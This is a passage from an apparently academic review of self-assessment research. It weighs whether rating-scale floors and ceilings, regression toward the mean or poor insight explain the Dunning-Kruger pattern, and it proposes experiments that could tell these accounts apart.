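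Wide beliefs alone do not produce a general upward shift. In the grammar study, the bottom quartile was at the 10th percentile and the top at the 89th. Truncated beliefs with a spread of 60 would give averages of 41 and 58. Adding 18 points, the average error of the whole class, gives 59 and 76, which is fairly close to the observed estimates of 61 and 70. But a belief that wide is almost flat across the scale, which means that students had hardly any idea of their rank, and the 18 points do not come from a floor or a ceiling. This is the noise-plus-bias account, with the ends of the scale causing the pull toward the middle.

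Greenberg and Cobeta reached a similar explanation without relying on the ends of the scale. They simulated people who place themselves somewhere between their true ability and the average, as a sensible person with little evidence would. The resulting line ran parallel to the one in their data but lay below it. When they added 6 IQ points to everyone's self-estimate, so that the average person estimated themselves to be at about the 65th percentile, the two lines nearly coincided.

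### The fit to the Moscow exam grades

The strongest evidence for the boundary-only account is Magnus and Peresetsky's close fit to 665 students' predictions of their grades. They first removed each year's average error, so the midpoint limit does not count against their account. The problem is that most of the grades were far from both ends of the scale. The average was 39.8, and only 14% of the students (about 93) got more than 60.

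They estimated the noise in two ways, and the estimates imply very different effects for the same grade. The table gives their random-bounds model's average prediction under each set of values.

| Grade | Maximum likelihood (noise 12.7) | Least squares (noise 29.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| 70 | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| 80 | 78.3 | 69.1 |

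With a noise standard deviation of 12.7, the ceiling is more than two standard deviations above a grade of 70 and lowers the average prediction there by about 0.3 of a point. Between 40 and 60, neither end of the scale has a visible effect. But the smoothed average of the real predictions falls well below the diagonal for strong students. The least-squares curve follows it closely and is more than 6 points below the diagonal at a grade of 70.

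Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the poor match at the top to the small number of strong students. This may explain why the smoothed line is uncertain there. They drew it with a bandwidth of 0.2, so each point is estimated from the nearest fifth of the students, and the points at the far right use largely the same 133 people. But if the line is too uncertain to be evidence against the first set of values, matching it is poor evidence for the second.

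Something other than a ceiling could also pull the line down at the top. Someone who writes down a prediction and then does unusually well in the second half of the exam may end up with a high grade and a prediction that looks too modest. This would happen even on a scale with no upper limit.

The match also depends on far more noise than the students showed. With noise of 29.6, the gap between prediction and grade for students heading for 40 would have a standard deviation of about 26, compared with the 12 to 13 observed in each year. About 9% of students with an average grade would hit the hard floor that comes with the least-squares values, and weaker students would hit it far more often. At least 59 of the 665 students should therefore have predicted exactly 0, but Magnus and Peresetsky report that none did.

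The difference between the two sets of values is easy to miss in summaries of the result. In the 2021 working paper, Magnus and Peresetsky wrote that the model "fits the data perfectly", which they softened to "almost perfectly" in the journal version. HSE University, where Peresetsky works, reported that realistic values of the three parameters describe the data almost perfectly. That description comes from the other set of values, not the realistic ones, which are the maximum likelihood values.

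Earlier students in the same course made errors of about the same size. *Grade Expectations* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2018) analysed the forecasts of 592 students who took the course between 2011 and 2015 and were offered the same bonus for an accurate guess. After adjustment for earlier grades, homework, gender and year, the typical remaining error was 13.5 points in the first exam, 12.5 in the second and 12.1 in the third.

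Magnus and Peresetsky's results also cast doubt on the assumption that the errors are pure chance. In all three exams, earlier achievement predicted how far a student's forecast would exceed the grade. In the second exam, ten more points in first-year statistics went with a forecast about 2.5 points lower relative to the grade, other things being equal, and women's forecasts were about 3 points lower than men's on the same measure. Unbiased noise should not depend on earlier grades or gender. The evidence on earlier grades is weaker, though, because they left out forecasts of 25 or less to avoid students who were playing for the bonus. This cut-off removes weak students with low expectations but keeps weak students with high ones, which can itself produce some of the link between a poor record and too much optimism.

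Published criticism of the 2022 fit is hard to find. Dunning replied to statistical explanations in *The Psychologist* on 7 March 2022, before Magnus and Peresetsky's article came out on 25 March. He discussed regression and unreliable tests, but not the ends of scales. Adamecz and colleagues found no S-shape, but this is only indirect evidence about the fit, because general self-assessments from childhood are very different from predictions of an exam grade.

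### Replies open to Magnus and Peresetsky

The noise of 29.6 could instead represent private uncertainty, which need not show up as scatter. Students would then have wide beliefs, rule out impossible grades and report the average of what was left. This predicts a report of 62 for a student heading for 70, close to the 64 on the fitted curve, but 32 for a student heading for 20, where the fitted curve is at 24. Truncation strong enough to explain the best students' reports therefore makes weak students far more optimistic than they are in the data.

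They have a better reply in the "soft" bounds they suggest for human height, where no value is ruled out but extreme ones hardly occur. Students in this course probably knew that very high and very low grades were rare. Suppose the students kept their answers between 15 and 70, as if the scale ended there, with the realistic noise of 12.7.

| Grade | Bounds at 15 and 70, noise 12.7 | Least-squares curve |
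|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| 60 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| 70 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| 80 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

This reproduces the curve to within 2 points at every grade in the table, without the implausible noise. Some details would need work, since half of the students heading for 70 would write exactly 70, but random scatter near the soft ends could fix that.

The reply preserves the fit, but the bounds of 15 and 70 don't come from the exam, and the only reason to choose them is that they match the curve. They represent students' beliefs about which grades are usual, and adjusting an estimate to fit such a belief is much the same as pulling it toward a typical grade. The explanation then depends on how people judge themselves, which is the kind of explanation Magnus and Peresetsky wanted to make unnecessary.

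Soft bounds could even explain why the bottom quartiles in the 1999 data placed themselves above the midpoint of the printed scale. If Cornell students could not imagine ranking below the 30th percentile, their scale would run from 30 to 99, with its midpoint at 64.5, and the bottom quartiles' answers would mostly fall below that. But if nobody in a class can imagine being in the bottom 30%, the class has a general tendency to overrate itself, regardless of where the printed scale ends.

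## Whether high performers underestimate when the scale leaves them room

A ceiling can lower strong performers' self-estimates only if those performers are close to it. If the ceiling causes them to underestimate themselves, the underestimation should shrink on tasks that leave them room and stay about the same when a researcher changes the task but keeps the scale. Several groups have collected data relevant to both predictions, mostly for other purposes.

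### Harder questions on the same scale

Burson, Larrick and Klayman, who wrote the two equations of the noise-plus-bias account, asked people to estimate their percentile rank on tasks of different difficulty. They built on Kruger's earlier finding that people rank themselves above their peers on tasks that feel easy and below them on tasks that feel hard. Someone who struggles with a quiz notices their own difficulty but doesn't take enough account of other people's.

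In three studies with 12 tasks, people's errors in estimating their own percentile changed with the difficulty of the task. On an easy trivia quiz, the top quartile scored at the 89th percentile but guessed the 72nd. On a moderately hard one, it scored at the 86th but guessed the 58th. The underestimate grew from 17 points to 28, although the top quartile had slightly more room above it on the harder quiz. On the hardest tasks, the best performers' estimates were less accurate than the worst performers'.

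The boundary-only account can't produce this reversal, because unbiased noise lowers estimates near the ceiling by as much as it raises them near the floor. Even if people are less sure of their rank after a hard quiz, the added noise would push the top quartile's estimates further down and the bottom quartile's further up. Ehrlinger and colleagues, who dispute Burson and colleagues' conclusion, instead describe people at every level of skill thinking they had done badly compared with others after a difficult task, so that poor performers looked quite accurate and top performers looked far too modest.

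Krajč and Ortmann's model, which assumes a skewed pool of talent, doesn't explain these results either. Hard quizzes tend to bunch scores near the bottom, and in the model this bunching makes the overestimates of the weakest performers larger relative to the underestimates of the strongest. In these experiments, hard tasks made them relatively smaller.

One task was Word Prospector, a game in which players earn points by making words from the letters of a longer word. The game has no stated maximum score, although ranks still had a top. Burson and colleagues also sorted players by their score on one word and measured them on the other, to avoid using the same score for both. Luck would in any case affect high and low performers alike, so it can't explain why the less accurate group changes with difficulty.

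In reply, Ehrlinger and colleagues pointed out that the 1999 tests had not been easy, with average scores between 49% and 66%, and that the weakest students had still overestimated themselves. They also objected that trivia and word games are unfamiliar, which leaves people unusually unsure of how others will do. Their own studies therefore used real-life tasks, such as a course exam.

The objection to the choice of tasks is reasonable, but the first point misses the argument, which is about how hard a task feels. On the exam, students scored 71% on average and thought they had scored 80%. The weakest and strongest quartiles both guessed that the average student had scored about 78%. The students thought the exam had gone well, and when a task feels easy, Burson and colleagues also expect the weakest performers to misjudge themselves more than the strongest do.

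### Raw scores with room above them

Ehrlinger and colleagues asked people to estimate both their raw scores and their ranks on four tests. The first was an exam, and 124 psychology students estimated their results before handing in their papers. The second was a ten-question gun safety test at a clay-target shooting competition, taken by 46 people who averaged more than 34 years of experience with firearms. The other two were logic tests for undergraduates. On one, the experimenters offered some students $100 for guessing their score exactly. On the other, some students expected a professor to interview them about their answers.

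| Test | People in top quartile | Actual score | Estimated score | Maximum | Actual rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology exam | 27 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 40 | 87 | 73 |
| Gun safety | 12 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10 | 87 | 62 |
| Logic, cash prize | 9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 20 | 92 | 69 |
| Logic, interview | 8 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 10 | 89 | 71 |

The top quartile underestimated its raw score significantly on three of the four tests. On the logic test with a cash prize, where it had room to overestimate by five questions, it underestimated by only half a question, which could easily be chance. The nine people in that quartile also placed themselves 23 percentile points too low.

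The published *t* values give the spread of each group's errors, as they did for the 1999 tests, and that spread shows how much a ceiling could have contributed to the underestimates. Under censoring, the ceiling lowers the average estimate by about 0.1 of a point on the exam, 0.1 of a question on the gun test, and less than that on the two logic tests. This is between 5% and 10% of each underestimate. The effect is larger for people with nearly full marks, but even for a student who scored 38 out of 40 on the exam, the ceiling would lower the estimate by only about 0.6 of a point.

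Truncation could lower estimates more. It would lower the estimate of a student with 34.8 points to 32.9 if her belief about her score had a standard deviation of about 6 points. That much doubt is plausible for someone who has just written three essays.

The last logic test is harder to explain that way. Its bottom quartile got 5 questions out of 10 right, so it had equal room on both sides, and neither censoring nor truncation should have moved its average estimate. It overestimated by 1.6 questions. The top quartile, less than one question from the ceiling, underestimated by 1.6. The class as a whole estimated its average score correctly. The two quartiles made equal and opposite errors despite having very different amounts of room, as expected from regression when there is no general shift. With 11 people in the bottom quartile and 8 in the top, the near-perfect match is partly luck.

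On the exam, students overestimated their scores by 3.5 points on average. Subtracting this average changes the bottom quartile's error from +8.2 to +4.7 points and the top quartile's from −1.9 to −5.4. The strongest students were nearly right about their scores because the class's general optimism offset most of their tendency to guess low.

Much of the top students' tendency to underestimate their scores came from luck on the test. Ehrlinger and colleagues recorded the same students' scores on a second exam five weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50. The standard correction divides the slope of the line relating estimates to scores by this correlation, which doubles the slope here, and keeps the line passing through the class average. On the corrected line, the top quartile's underestimate falls from 1.7 points to 0.2, while the bottom quartile's overestimate falls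 only from 8.4 to 7.2. Some of the top students had scored higher than they usually would, and their estimates were closer to their usual scores. The correction is probably a little too strong, because it treats any real improvement or decline over the five weeks as luck.

Politeness doesn't seem to explain high performers' underestimates either. Offering $100 for an accurate estimate made no significant difference to the estimates of weak or strong students. Nobody won the $100, and only two students came close enough for the smaller prize. Among the gun owners, a $10 reward for accurate confidence ratings seemed to make the weakest more overconfident, if it had any effect.

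Strong performers can also underestimate their scores when participants as a whole underestimate theirs, as the top performers did in the 2022 puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues.

### Strong performers who overestimate

Ehrlinger and colleagues found a case where strong performers guessed too high on average, which should never happen if a ceiling or a fixed habit of modesty governed their estimates. At a Cornell debating tournament, two-person teams debated six rounds without hearing any results. After each round, debaters guessed whether their team had won, where the judge had ranked them among the four speakers, and what score the judge had given them.

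| Measure | Top quartile, actual | Top quartile, estimated | Bottom quartile, actual | Bottom quartile, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 77% | 95% | 22% | 59% |
| Rank among four speakers (4 is best) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Judge's score (out of 30) | 26.4 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 24.9 |

The 11 best debaters overestimated their wins by 18 points, out of a possible 23, but judged their speaker rank and score almost perfectly. The tournament's rules probably explain part of the overestimate. Organisers paired winners with winners after each round, so good teams met increasingly strong opponents and lost more often than they would have against random ones. A debater who forgot this would expect too many wins. The speaker scores are a cleaner test because they did not depend on earlier rounds. Judges almost never gave more than 27, so in practice the scale ended just above the top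 group's scores, yet these debaters' estimates showed no bias in either direction.

The reversal is just as clear on a short test with tempting wrong answers. In *Intuitive Errors Predict Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2021), 169 people answered seven such questions and estimated how many they had got right. The 12 best averaged 4.25 and guessed 5.25, with nearly three questions of room above their score. Estimates hardly depended on scores, as participants who averaged 0.56 guessed 4.81 and those who scored exactly 3 guessed 4.68.

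The average participant got 1.8 questions right, gave the tempting wrong answer to 3.2 more, and estimated a score of 4.85. The right answers and the tempting wrong ones add up to 5.0, so people seem to have counted both as correct. The test was hard but didn't feel hard, and everyone's estimate shifted upward by about three questions. This fits both Burson and colleagues' emphasis on perceived difficulty and Kruger and Dunning's point that people can't see errors that look right to them. Even the best performers overestimated, since they too gave some of the tempting wrong answers.

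Competitive players are another useful group because they know how good they are. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013), members of a bridge club predicted their result before each session for two months and learned afterwards how accurate they had been. They knew where they stood relative to the others and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting better results than they got, in the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. Simons also cites a study by Park and Santos-Pinto in which chess and poker players predicted their tournament scores. They were overconfident on average, the weaker players more so than the better ones.

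These players knew their own standing well, so there was little noise for a scale boundary to distort. Their predictions were still uncertain because cards and opponents vary from one session to the next, but they had seen how much their results varied. Simons suggests that weaker players may be more inclined to think they will do better this time. That is neither a boundary effect nor poor insight into one's own skill, and it would make weak players overestimate without giving strong players a reason to guess low.

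Feedback can also affect high and low performers differently while the scale stays the same. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a study by Hacker and others that tracked students through a semester of exams. Good students became more accurate at predicting their next result, but the poorest students did not. If the scale's ceiling had been pulling the good students' predictions down, that effect could have weakened only because they became more certain, so most of their earlier error came from something they could learn.

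### Mistakes about oneself and about everyone else

To estimate their percentile, people have to guess both how well they did and how well everyone else did. Hartwig and Dunlosky (2014), in *The contribution of judgment scale to the unskilled-and-unaware phenomenon*, collected percentile and number-correct judgments from the same people in four studies, and concluded that having to evaluate others can exaggerate both overconfidence and underconfidence. The top quartiles on Ehrlinger and colleagues' four tests fit this conclusion. As a share of the scale, their errors were larger for rank than for score on all four tests, and almost nine times as large on the logic test with a cash prize.

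Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to work out which of the two guesses causes people to misjudge their rank. They combined their exam data with the 1999 logic, grammar and card-puzzle studies, in which participants had estimated their own raw score and the average participant's. For each study, they fitted an equation that predicts a person's percentile estimate from those two guesses. Across the four studies, each extra percentage point people gave themselves raised their estimated rank by about 1 percentile point, and each extra point they gave the average person lowered it by about 0.56.

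They then replaced one guess at a time with the true figure, keeping the rest of the equation the same, to estimate what rank each person would have given with better information. Because the equation adds its terms, the two corrections can also be added, and the fourth column of figures below shows the result for the top quartiles.

| Test | Estimated rank | Own score corrected | Average score corrected | Both corrected | Actual rank |
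|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69 | 78 | 68 | 78 | 86 |
| Grammar | 70 | 67 | 76 | 73 | 89 |
| Card puzzles | 79 | 88 | 90 | 99 | 90 |
| Psychology exam | 73 | 79 | 79 | 85 | 87 |
| Average | 74 | 79 | 80 | 86 | 88 |

On average, the two mistakes account for 12 of the 14 points by which top students underestimated their rank, in roughly equal shares. That leaves little for the ceiling of the percentile scale to explain. But the average combines large errors in opposite directions. With perfect information about both scores, top students would still place themselves 15 points too low in grammar, but 9 points too high in the card puzzles. The grammar gap is large enough that a ceiling, or a general reluctance to claim a very high rank, could play a real part.

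The correction for one's own score also includes some ceiling effect, because the top students had perfect scores on the card puzzles and could not overestimate them.

The other correction is about peers, and it supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation of top performers' modesty. The average participant in these studies got 61% right, but top students guessed that the average was 74% and bottom students guessed 70%. Both groups overestimated how well others did, and the top students did so by significantly more.

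The bottom quartiles, by contrast, placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, when their actual position was the 13th. Knowing their own scores would have lowered their estimate to the 28th, while knowing the average score would have raised it to the 63rd. Knowing both would have left it at about the 33rd, still 20 points too high. The floor of the percentile scale may account for part of that gap, because students with accurate information about scores can still be unsure how many people scored lower.

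The method is limited for both low and high performers because nobody told the students their true scores. The equation only describes how estimates of rank and estimates of scores were related across students. People who learned that they had scored far lower than they thought might also rethink how hard the test was for others. The 1999 grammar experiment is better evidence because students got new information by grading five classmates' tests, after which the top students raised their estimated rank.

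### Turning a rating into an IQ

Some studies ask people to rate their intelligence rather than estimate how many questions they answered correctly. The researcher then has to decide how ratings correspond to test scores, and that decision can determine whether high scorers appear to underestimate or overestimate themselves.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) asked 929 people to mark their intelligence relative to others on a row of 25 boxes. They converted the boxes to IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of 5 and compared these with scores on an intelligence test. They reasoned that if people with low IQs have less insight into their own intelligence, their self-assessments should scatter more widely around the line relating self-assessment to test score. The correlation between IQ and distance from the line was −0.05, so the scatter was about the same at every IQ level.

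Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings to IQ scores. Someone who marks box 20 of 25 probably means that they are smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded it as 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Hiller proposed reading the boxes as percentiles and converting those to IQ using the bell curve.

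| Box marked | IQ in the 2020 study | IQ by Hiller's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 69 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 23 | 150 | 119 |
| 25 | 160 | 131 |

If someone with an IQ of 120 marks box 20, she overestimates herself by 15 points on the original conversion but underestimates herself by 8 on Hiller's. The conversion also changes the highest IQ a person can report. Someone with an IQ of 130 has 30 points of room above her on the original conversion and less than one point on Hiller's, although she sees the same row of boxes.

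High scorers in the 2020 study overestimated their IQs on average, which is unusual, and Hiller takes this as a sign that the conversion had inflated their answers. He admits that his own conversion rests on the untested assumption that people treat the boxes as something like percentiles. A person might instead think of box 20 as "well above average" with no percentage in mind.

In their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reanalysed their data with Hiller's conversion and still found no evidence that insight varies with intelligence. They also reported that the one study they could find with percentile ratings of intelligence largely failed to support the hypothesis when they tested it for a curve. So Hiller's objection doesn't restore support for the poor-insight account in these data. The objection still matters for the top scorers, because tests of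 scatter and curvature don't show whether the whole line lies too high or too low, and a conversion can raise or lower its upper end by 30 points.

Other researchers avoid choosing a conversion by rescaling the ratings to have the same mean and spread as the test scores. Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden did this in 2023 with two questions from an American survey, rescaling the self-ratings to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and found a modest effect in the direction of poor insight. Their method guarantees that high scorers appear to underestimate themselves, because of regression toward the mean. If the correlation were 0.4, people with an IQ of 130 would have an average rescaled self-rating of 112, however high their original ratings were.

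The British cohort data also can't show whether the ablest children underestimated their ability, because Adamecz and colleagues standardised both the ability index and the self-assessment index. Their evidence concerns the bend in the line. They repeated the analysis without the top and bottom 5% of the ability range, and again without the top and bottom 10%, to check that the less reliable scores at the extremes were not responsible for the bend.

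Greenberg and Cobeta asked people how many of 100 others they would beat on an accurate IQ test, so the answers needed no conversion. The top quarter answered 70 on average, which looks like an underestimate of 17 or 18 points.

The question was about a perfectly accurate test, though, and their test was not perfectly accurate. They estimate that its scores correlate at 0.75 with general intelligence. If scores and intelligence both follow bell curves, the people in the top quarter of scores average only about the 78th percentile in intelligence, because some of them got there by luck. That group's answer of 70 is therefore about 8 points too low. By the same calculation, the bottom quarter's true average is about the 22nd percentile, so its answer of 63 is still about 40 points too high. This correction removes more than half of the top quarter's apparent underestimate without any reference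 to a ceiling, but leaves most of the bottom quarter's overestimate.

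## Experiments that would separate the accounts

On a percentile scale from 0 to 99, a person's distance from the nearer end and distance from the average always add up to 49.5. A student at the 90th percentile is 9 points from the top and 40.5 from the average, while a student at the 70th is 29 points from the top and 20.5 from the average. The boundary-only account predicts that errors grow as people get closer to an end of the scale, and regression toward the mean predicts that errors grow with distance from the average. For percentile ranks these are the same prediction, so a finding that errors grow toward the ends can't favour either account.

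Changing the comparison group would not separate the boundary-only account from regression, because it moves the ends of the scale and the average together. Suppose a student at the 90th percentile transfers to a selective class, where she ranks at the 50th. She now has 49 points of room above her, so the boundary-only account predicts that she will stop underestimating herself. Regression predicts the same thing, because she is now also the average student.

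A researcher could instead keep the original participants and ask them to compare themselves with the selective class. Some of the top scorers would still owe their scores to luck, and their self-estimates would still fall below their scores. But people also pull uncertain estimates toward a rank they regard as typical. Nobody knows in advance whether that rank would be the middle of their own class or of the selective one, so the noise-plus-bias account could fit either result.

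Raw scores are more promising for separating the accounts, because the test sets the ends of the scale while the people taking it determine the average. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), an analysis of midterm and final marks in one course, models both mechanisms. The ceiling is a cap on recorded marks. Regression occurs because each student has a stable ability, so a student with a lucky midterm mark falls back toward that ability on the final. Versions of the model without the ability shared by both exams lose the regression but keep the cap.

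### Quizzes that moved the average to the ends

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) illustrates that raw scores are not enough by themselves. In its experiment, 82 people took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, six easy, six medium and six hard. Participants moved 11 sliders to show how likely they thought each score from 0 to 10 was, and a payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Moore and Healy then averaged each set of probabilities into one expected score.

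| Quiz | Average score | Average expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Moore and Healy explain the errors by what people expected beforehand, which was a score of 5.36 on average. As in the model of Jansen and colleagues, people combine that expectation with their impression of how the quiz went:

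expected score = *w* · prior expectation + (1 − *w*) · impression

The weight *w* is larger for people who trust their impression less. The theory needs no floor or ceiling, and Moore and Healy apply it to judgments that have neither, such as how long a job will take.

A boundary on the scale also explains Moore and Healy's data, which they explained without one. On the hard quizzes, the errors in people's estimates of their own scores had a standard deviation of 1.50. If people's beliefs about their scores were that wide and they ruled out scores below 0, someone with 0.71 right answers would expect 1.49, an overestimate of 0.78. The observed overestimate was 0.79. On the easy quizzes, where the errors had a standard deviation of 0.93, ruling out scores above 10 would lower the estimate by 0.20, and the observed underestimate was 0.22. Using the spread of the errors as the width of people's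 beliefs is a guess, but with it the boundary explanation fits almost perfectly. The average score was near 0 on the hard quizzes and near 10 on the easy ones, so these quizzes could not separate the two explanations.

### Moving the ends and leaving the people alone

A researcher could separate the accounts by widening the test's scale. Everyone answers the same 20 core questions, and a random half of the participants also get ten questions that practically everyone can answer and ten that nobody can. The extra questions raise every score by ten, so people's ranking and distance from the average stay the same. The only change is that the scale extends ten points further below and above the scores.

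In a hypothetical class, a weak group averages 4 on the core questions, a middling group 10 and a strong group 16. Suppose that each student's belief about their score has a standard deviation of 6 questions, and that they rule out impossible scores and report the average of the remaining ones. Under this boundary-only rule, the weak group overestimates its score on the 20-question test by 2.5 questions and the strong group underestimates its score by 2.5. For the noise-plus-bias account, suppose instead that students pull their estimates toward the class average by just enough to produce the same errors. The example leaves out the general shift.

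| Group | Score out of 20 | Estimate, either account | Score out of 40 | Estimate, boundary-only | Estimate, noise-plus-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 6.5 | 14 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Middling | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong | 16 | 13.5 | 26 | 25.8 | 23.5 |

The accounts predict the same result on the short test, but their predictions for the long test differ by more than two questions. The poor-insight account also predicts that the weak group will still overestimate its score, since answering more questions doesn't teach people how to check their answers. Lengthening the test can therefore show whether the ends of the scale matter, but it can't distinguish between the other two accounts.

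The impossible questions should ask for written answers in a subject nobody has studied, because people know when they have left a line blank. If the questions are multiple-choice, weak students may think they got some of them right, which would add a new error to the one under study. The test should also have equal numbers of easy and impossible questions to keep the average score at half marks, because Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people underestimate their scores on a test that is easier than they expected.

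Adding only the ten easy questions gives a second check. The weak group then scores 14 out of 30 and the strong group 26 out of 30, so the weak group is farther from the floor but the strong group is no farther from the ceiling. Under the boundary-only rule, the weak group's error should shrink to 0.1, while the strong group should still guess about 2.6 too low. Under the noise-plus-bias account, any change should be the same for both groups.

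Greenberg and Cobeta moved the ends of a test's scale in their simulation, but none of the experiments on real people discussed here has done so while keeping the participants and the core questions the same.

### Points without a maximum

Another way to remove the ceiling is to score people on a task they can't finish. They might find as many words or solve as many sums as they can in a few minutes, then estimate their total. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would let totals go below zero, which removes the floor as well. Here, only the boundary-only account predicts that people at every skill level will estimate accurately on average.

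Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009), in *How to undo biased self-assessments*, came close to this design at a graduate school in Prague. They gave 49 students three minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. There were 22 sets and the students solved 6.85 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.55, so the ceiling was more than four standard deviations above the average. Students' estimates of how many sums they had solved were 0.89 higher on average for each additional sum solved. On the fitted line, a student who solved 3 estimated about 4.1. The errors were small, with a standard deviation of 1.65, so the floor could account for little more than 0.1 of that 1.1-sum overestimate even if students ruled out negative totals.

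The same students' estimates of rank followed their actual rank much less closely, with a slope of 0.29. They could count the sums they had solved, but they had only just met one another. The best and worst students were also close to the ends of the percentile scale, so this contrast between scores and ranks fits the boundary-only account and ignorance of other people equally well. The feedback half of the experiment is more informative. Eight weeks later, the students repeated the task, and a random half of them were first told their original scores and ranks.

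| Second round | Slope of estimated rank, feedback | Slope, no feedback | Average overestimate of rank, feedback | Average overestimate, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.72 | 0.21 | 2 points | 16 points |
| Comparing countries' populations | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 points | 20 points |

Both halves answered on the same scale, so its ends alone cannot explain the difference. Feedback on the sums made the line steeper and removed most of the general optimism. On the geography quiz, it removed the optimism but left the line flat, perhaps because the second round used different countries and a student's earlier rank did little to predict the new one. The general optimism and the shallow slope therefore seem to be separate effects that respond to different information, as the noise-plus-bias account assumes. With 45 students in the second round, though, the slopes are rough estimates. Feedback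 also does not always help. Moore and Healy's participants learned their results after every quiz, but their estimates did not steadily improve over 18 rounds.

The Prague students also predicted their marks and ranks in a microeconomics exam. Between the first and ninth weeks of the course, the slope of their rank predictions rose from 0.14 to 0.52. Nobody in either experiment ever placed themselves in the bottom fifth. Krajč and colleagues suggest that students may have hidden what they knew from the experimenters, or may have been unwilling to accept it. Either way, the students did not use the whole printed scale, so a researcher who wants to know how much room people have on the scale should ask them for the lowest and highest ranks they consider possible.

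In a 2008 working paper, Krajč also tested the truncation model of Krajč and Ortmann on these students. He tried every possible width of error and kept the one that best reproduced the spread of their estimates. For the exam, the best width was the largest the scale allowed, and the model still produced far smaller errors than the students made. For the sums, the best width was 9 out of 18 score levels in the first round and 3 out of 19 in the second. Krajč attributed the poor fit mainly to the students' scores, which did not follow the backward-J shape that the model assumes.

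IQ has no fixed maximum, although IQ tests do. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* compared self-estimated with measured IQ in four domains and found the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern in three. In the fourth, numerical intelligence, the lowest-scoring quarter's self-estimates did not differ significantly from their measured scores. Scale limits could explain this difference only if they affected numerical intelligence differently from the other three abilities.

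### The same rank on a different form

A researcher can also keep the test the same and change only the question. Half of the participants estimate their percentile rank, and the other half complete the sentence "only one person in ... did as well as I did". A student at the 88th percentile is about one in eight. On the percentile form she has 11 points above her and 88 below, but on the new form she can go down only to one in one and can go up without limit. The boundary-only account predicts that, on the new form, the average answer of students like her will no longer be too low and may even be too high. The other two accounts, in which her answer depends on her belief about her rank, predict that she will give the same rank on either form. Weak students would instead complete the sentence "I did better than one person in ...", which gives them unlimited room at the bottom. A few answers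 of one in a million would dominate an ordinary average, so the researcher should compare the logarithms of the answers.

*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* varied the question in a related way, by having participants rate their creativity both in absolute terms and relative to others, before and after the tasks. The conventional quartile analysis gave the Dunning-Kruger pattern in all four conditions. In the first of the paper's two studies, the interaction that marks the pattern was somewhat stronger for relative ratings, with effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.40, than for absolute ones, with 0.38 and 0.34. But absolute and relative ratings measure different things, so the comparison changes more than the form of the question.

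### Asking for the whole belief

Asking students for the probability of each possible score may show why their estimates are too high, which is not possible with a single number. Truncation moves the mean of a belief but leaves its peak in place, as with Sampaio and Wang's dots. In the invented class, a weak student with a score of 4 who rules out negative scores has a belief with its peak at 4, its median at 5.9 and its mean at 6.5. If she has instead pulled her estimate toward the class average, all three are close to 6.5. Truncation therefore puts the mean 2.5 questions above the peak, but only about half a question above the median, which would be hard to detect. Under the poor-insight account, the peak is too high for weak students and about right for strong ones.

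Moore and Healy's data could be sorted by quiz score to compare the score each person thought most likely with the mean of that person's probabilities. They used the most likely scores only to check whether people were too sure of themselves. The medium quizzes alone supplied almost 500 sets of probabilities, and the average score was near 6 out of 10, so most people had room to guess too high or too low. However, people's beliefs may be too narrow for the ends of the scale to matter much. The ranges that people were about 90% sure contained their score covered only 3.1 of the 11 possible scores, and the true score fell inside them 73% of the time.

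Sliders also have problems. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2019), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, told participants that a computer would bid at random, with every bid in a range equally likely. Most participants still reported beliefs with a peak somewhere inside the range. This habit would make both weak and strong students appear to pull their estimates toward the middle, so an experiment on self-assessment should measure it with a question about a random device. Reporting a distribution might also change what people think. Earlier research suggested that it reduces overconfidence, but Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that this research was confounded, and they ran ten studies without the confounds. The simplest precaution is to ask for the single estimate first in a random half of the sample.

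For ranks, one test that the ends of the scale can't distort is to ask people how likely they think they are to hold each rank. In a rational group, the average stated chance of being in the top half must be 50%, however uncertain people are and however the ends of the scale limit their beliefs. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give an example with three equal groups of drivers, who have accidents in a given period with probabilities of 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows their own group. Afterwards, 3/5 of all drivers have had no accident, and each of them can correctly conclude that they have a 5/9 chance of being in the best third. Most drivers then rightly think they are better than average. But the average chance of being in the best third is still 1/3, because 3/5 times 5/9 is 1/3 and the drivers who had an accident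 know they aren't in that group.

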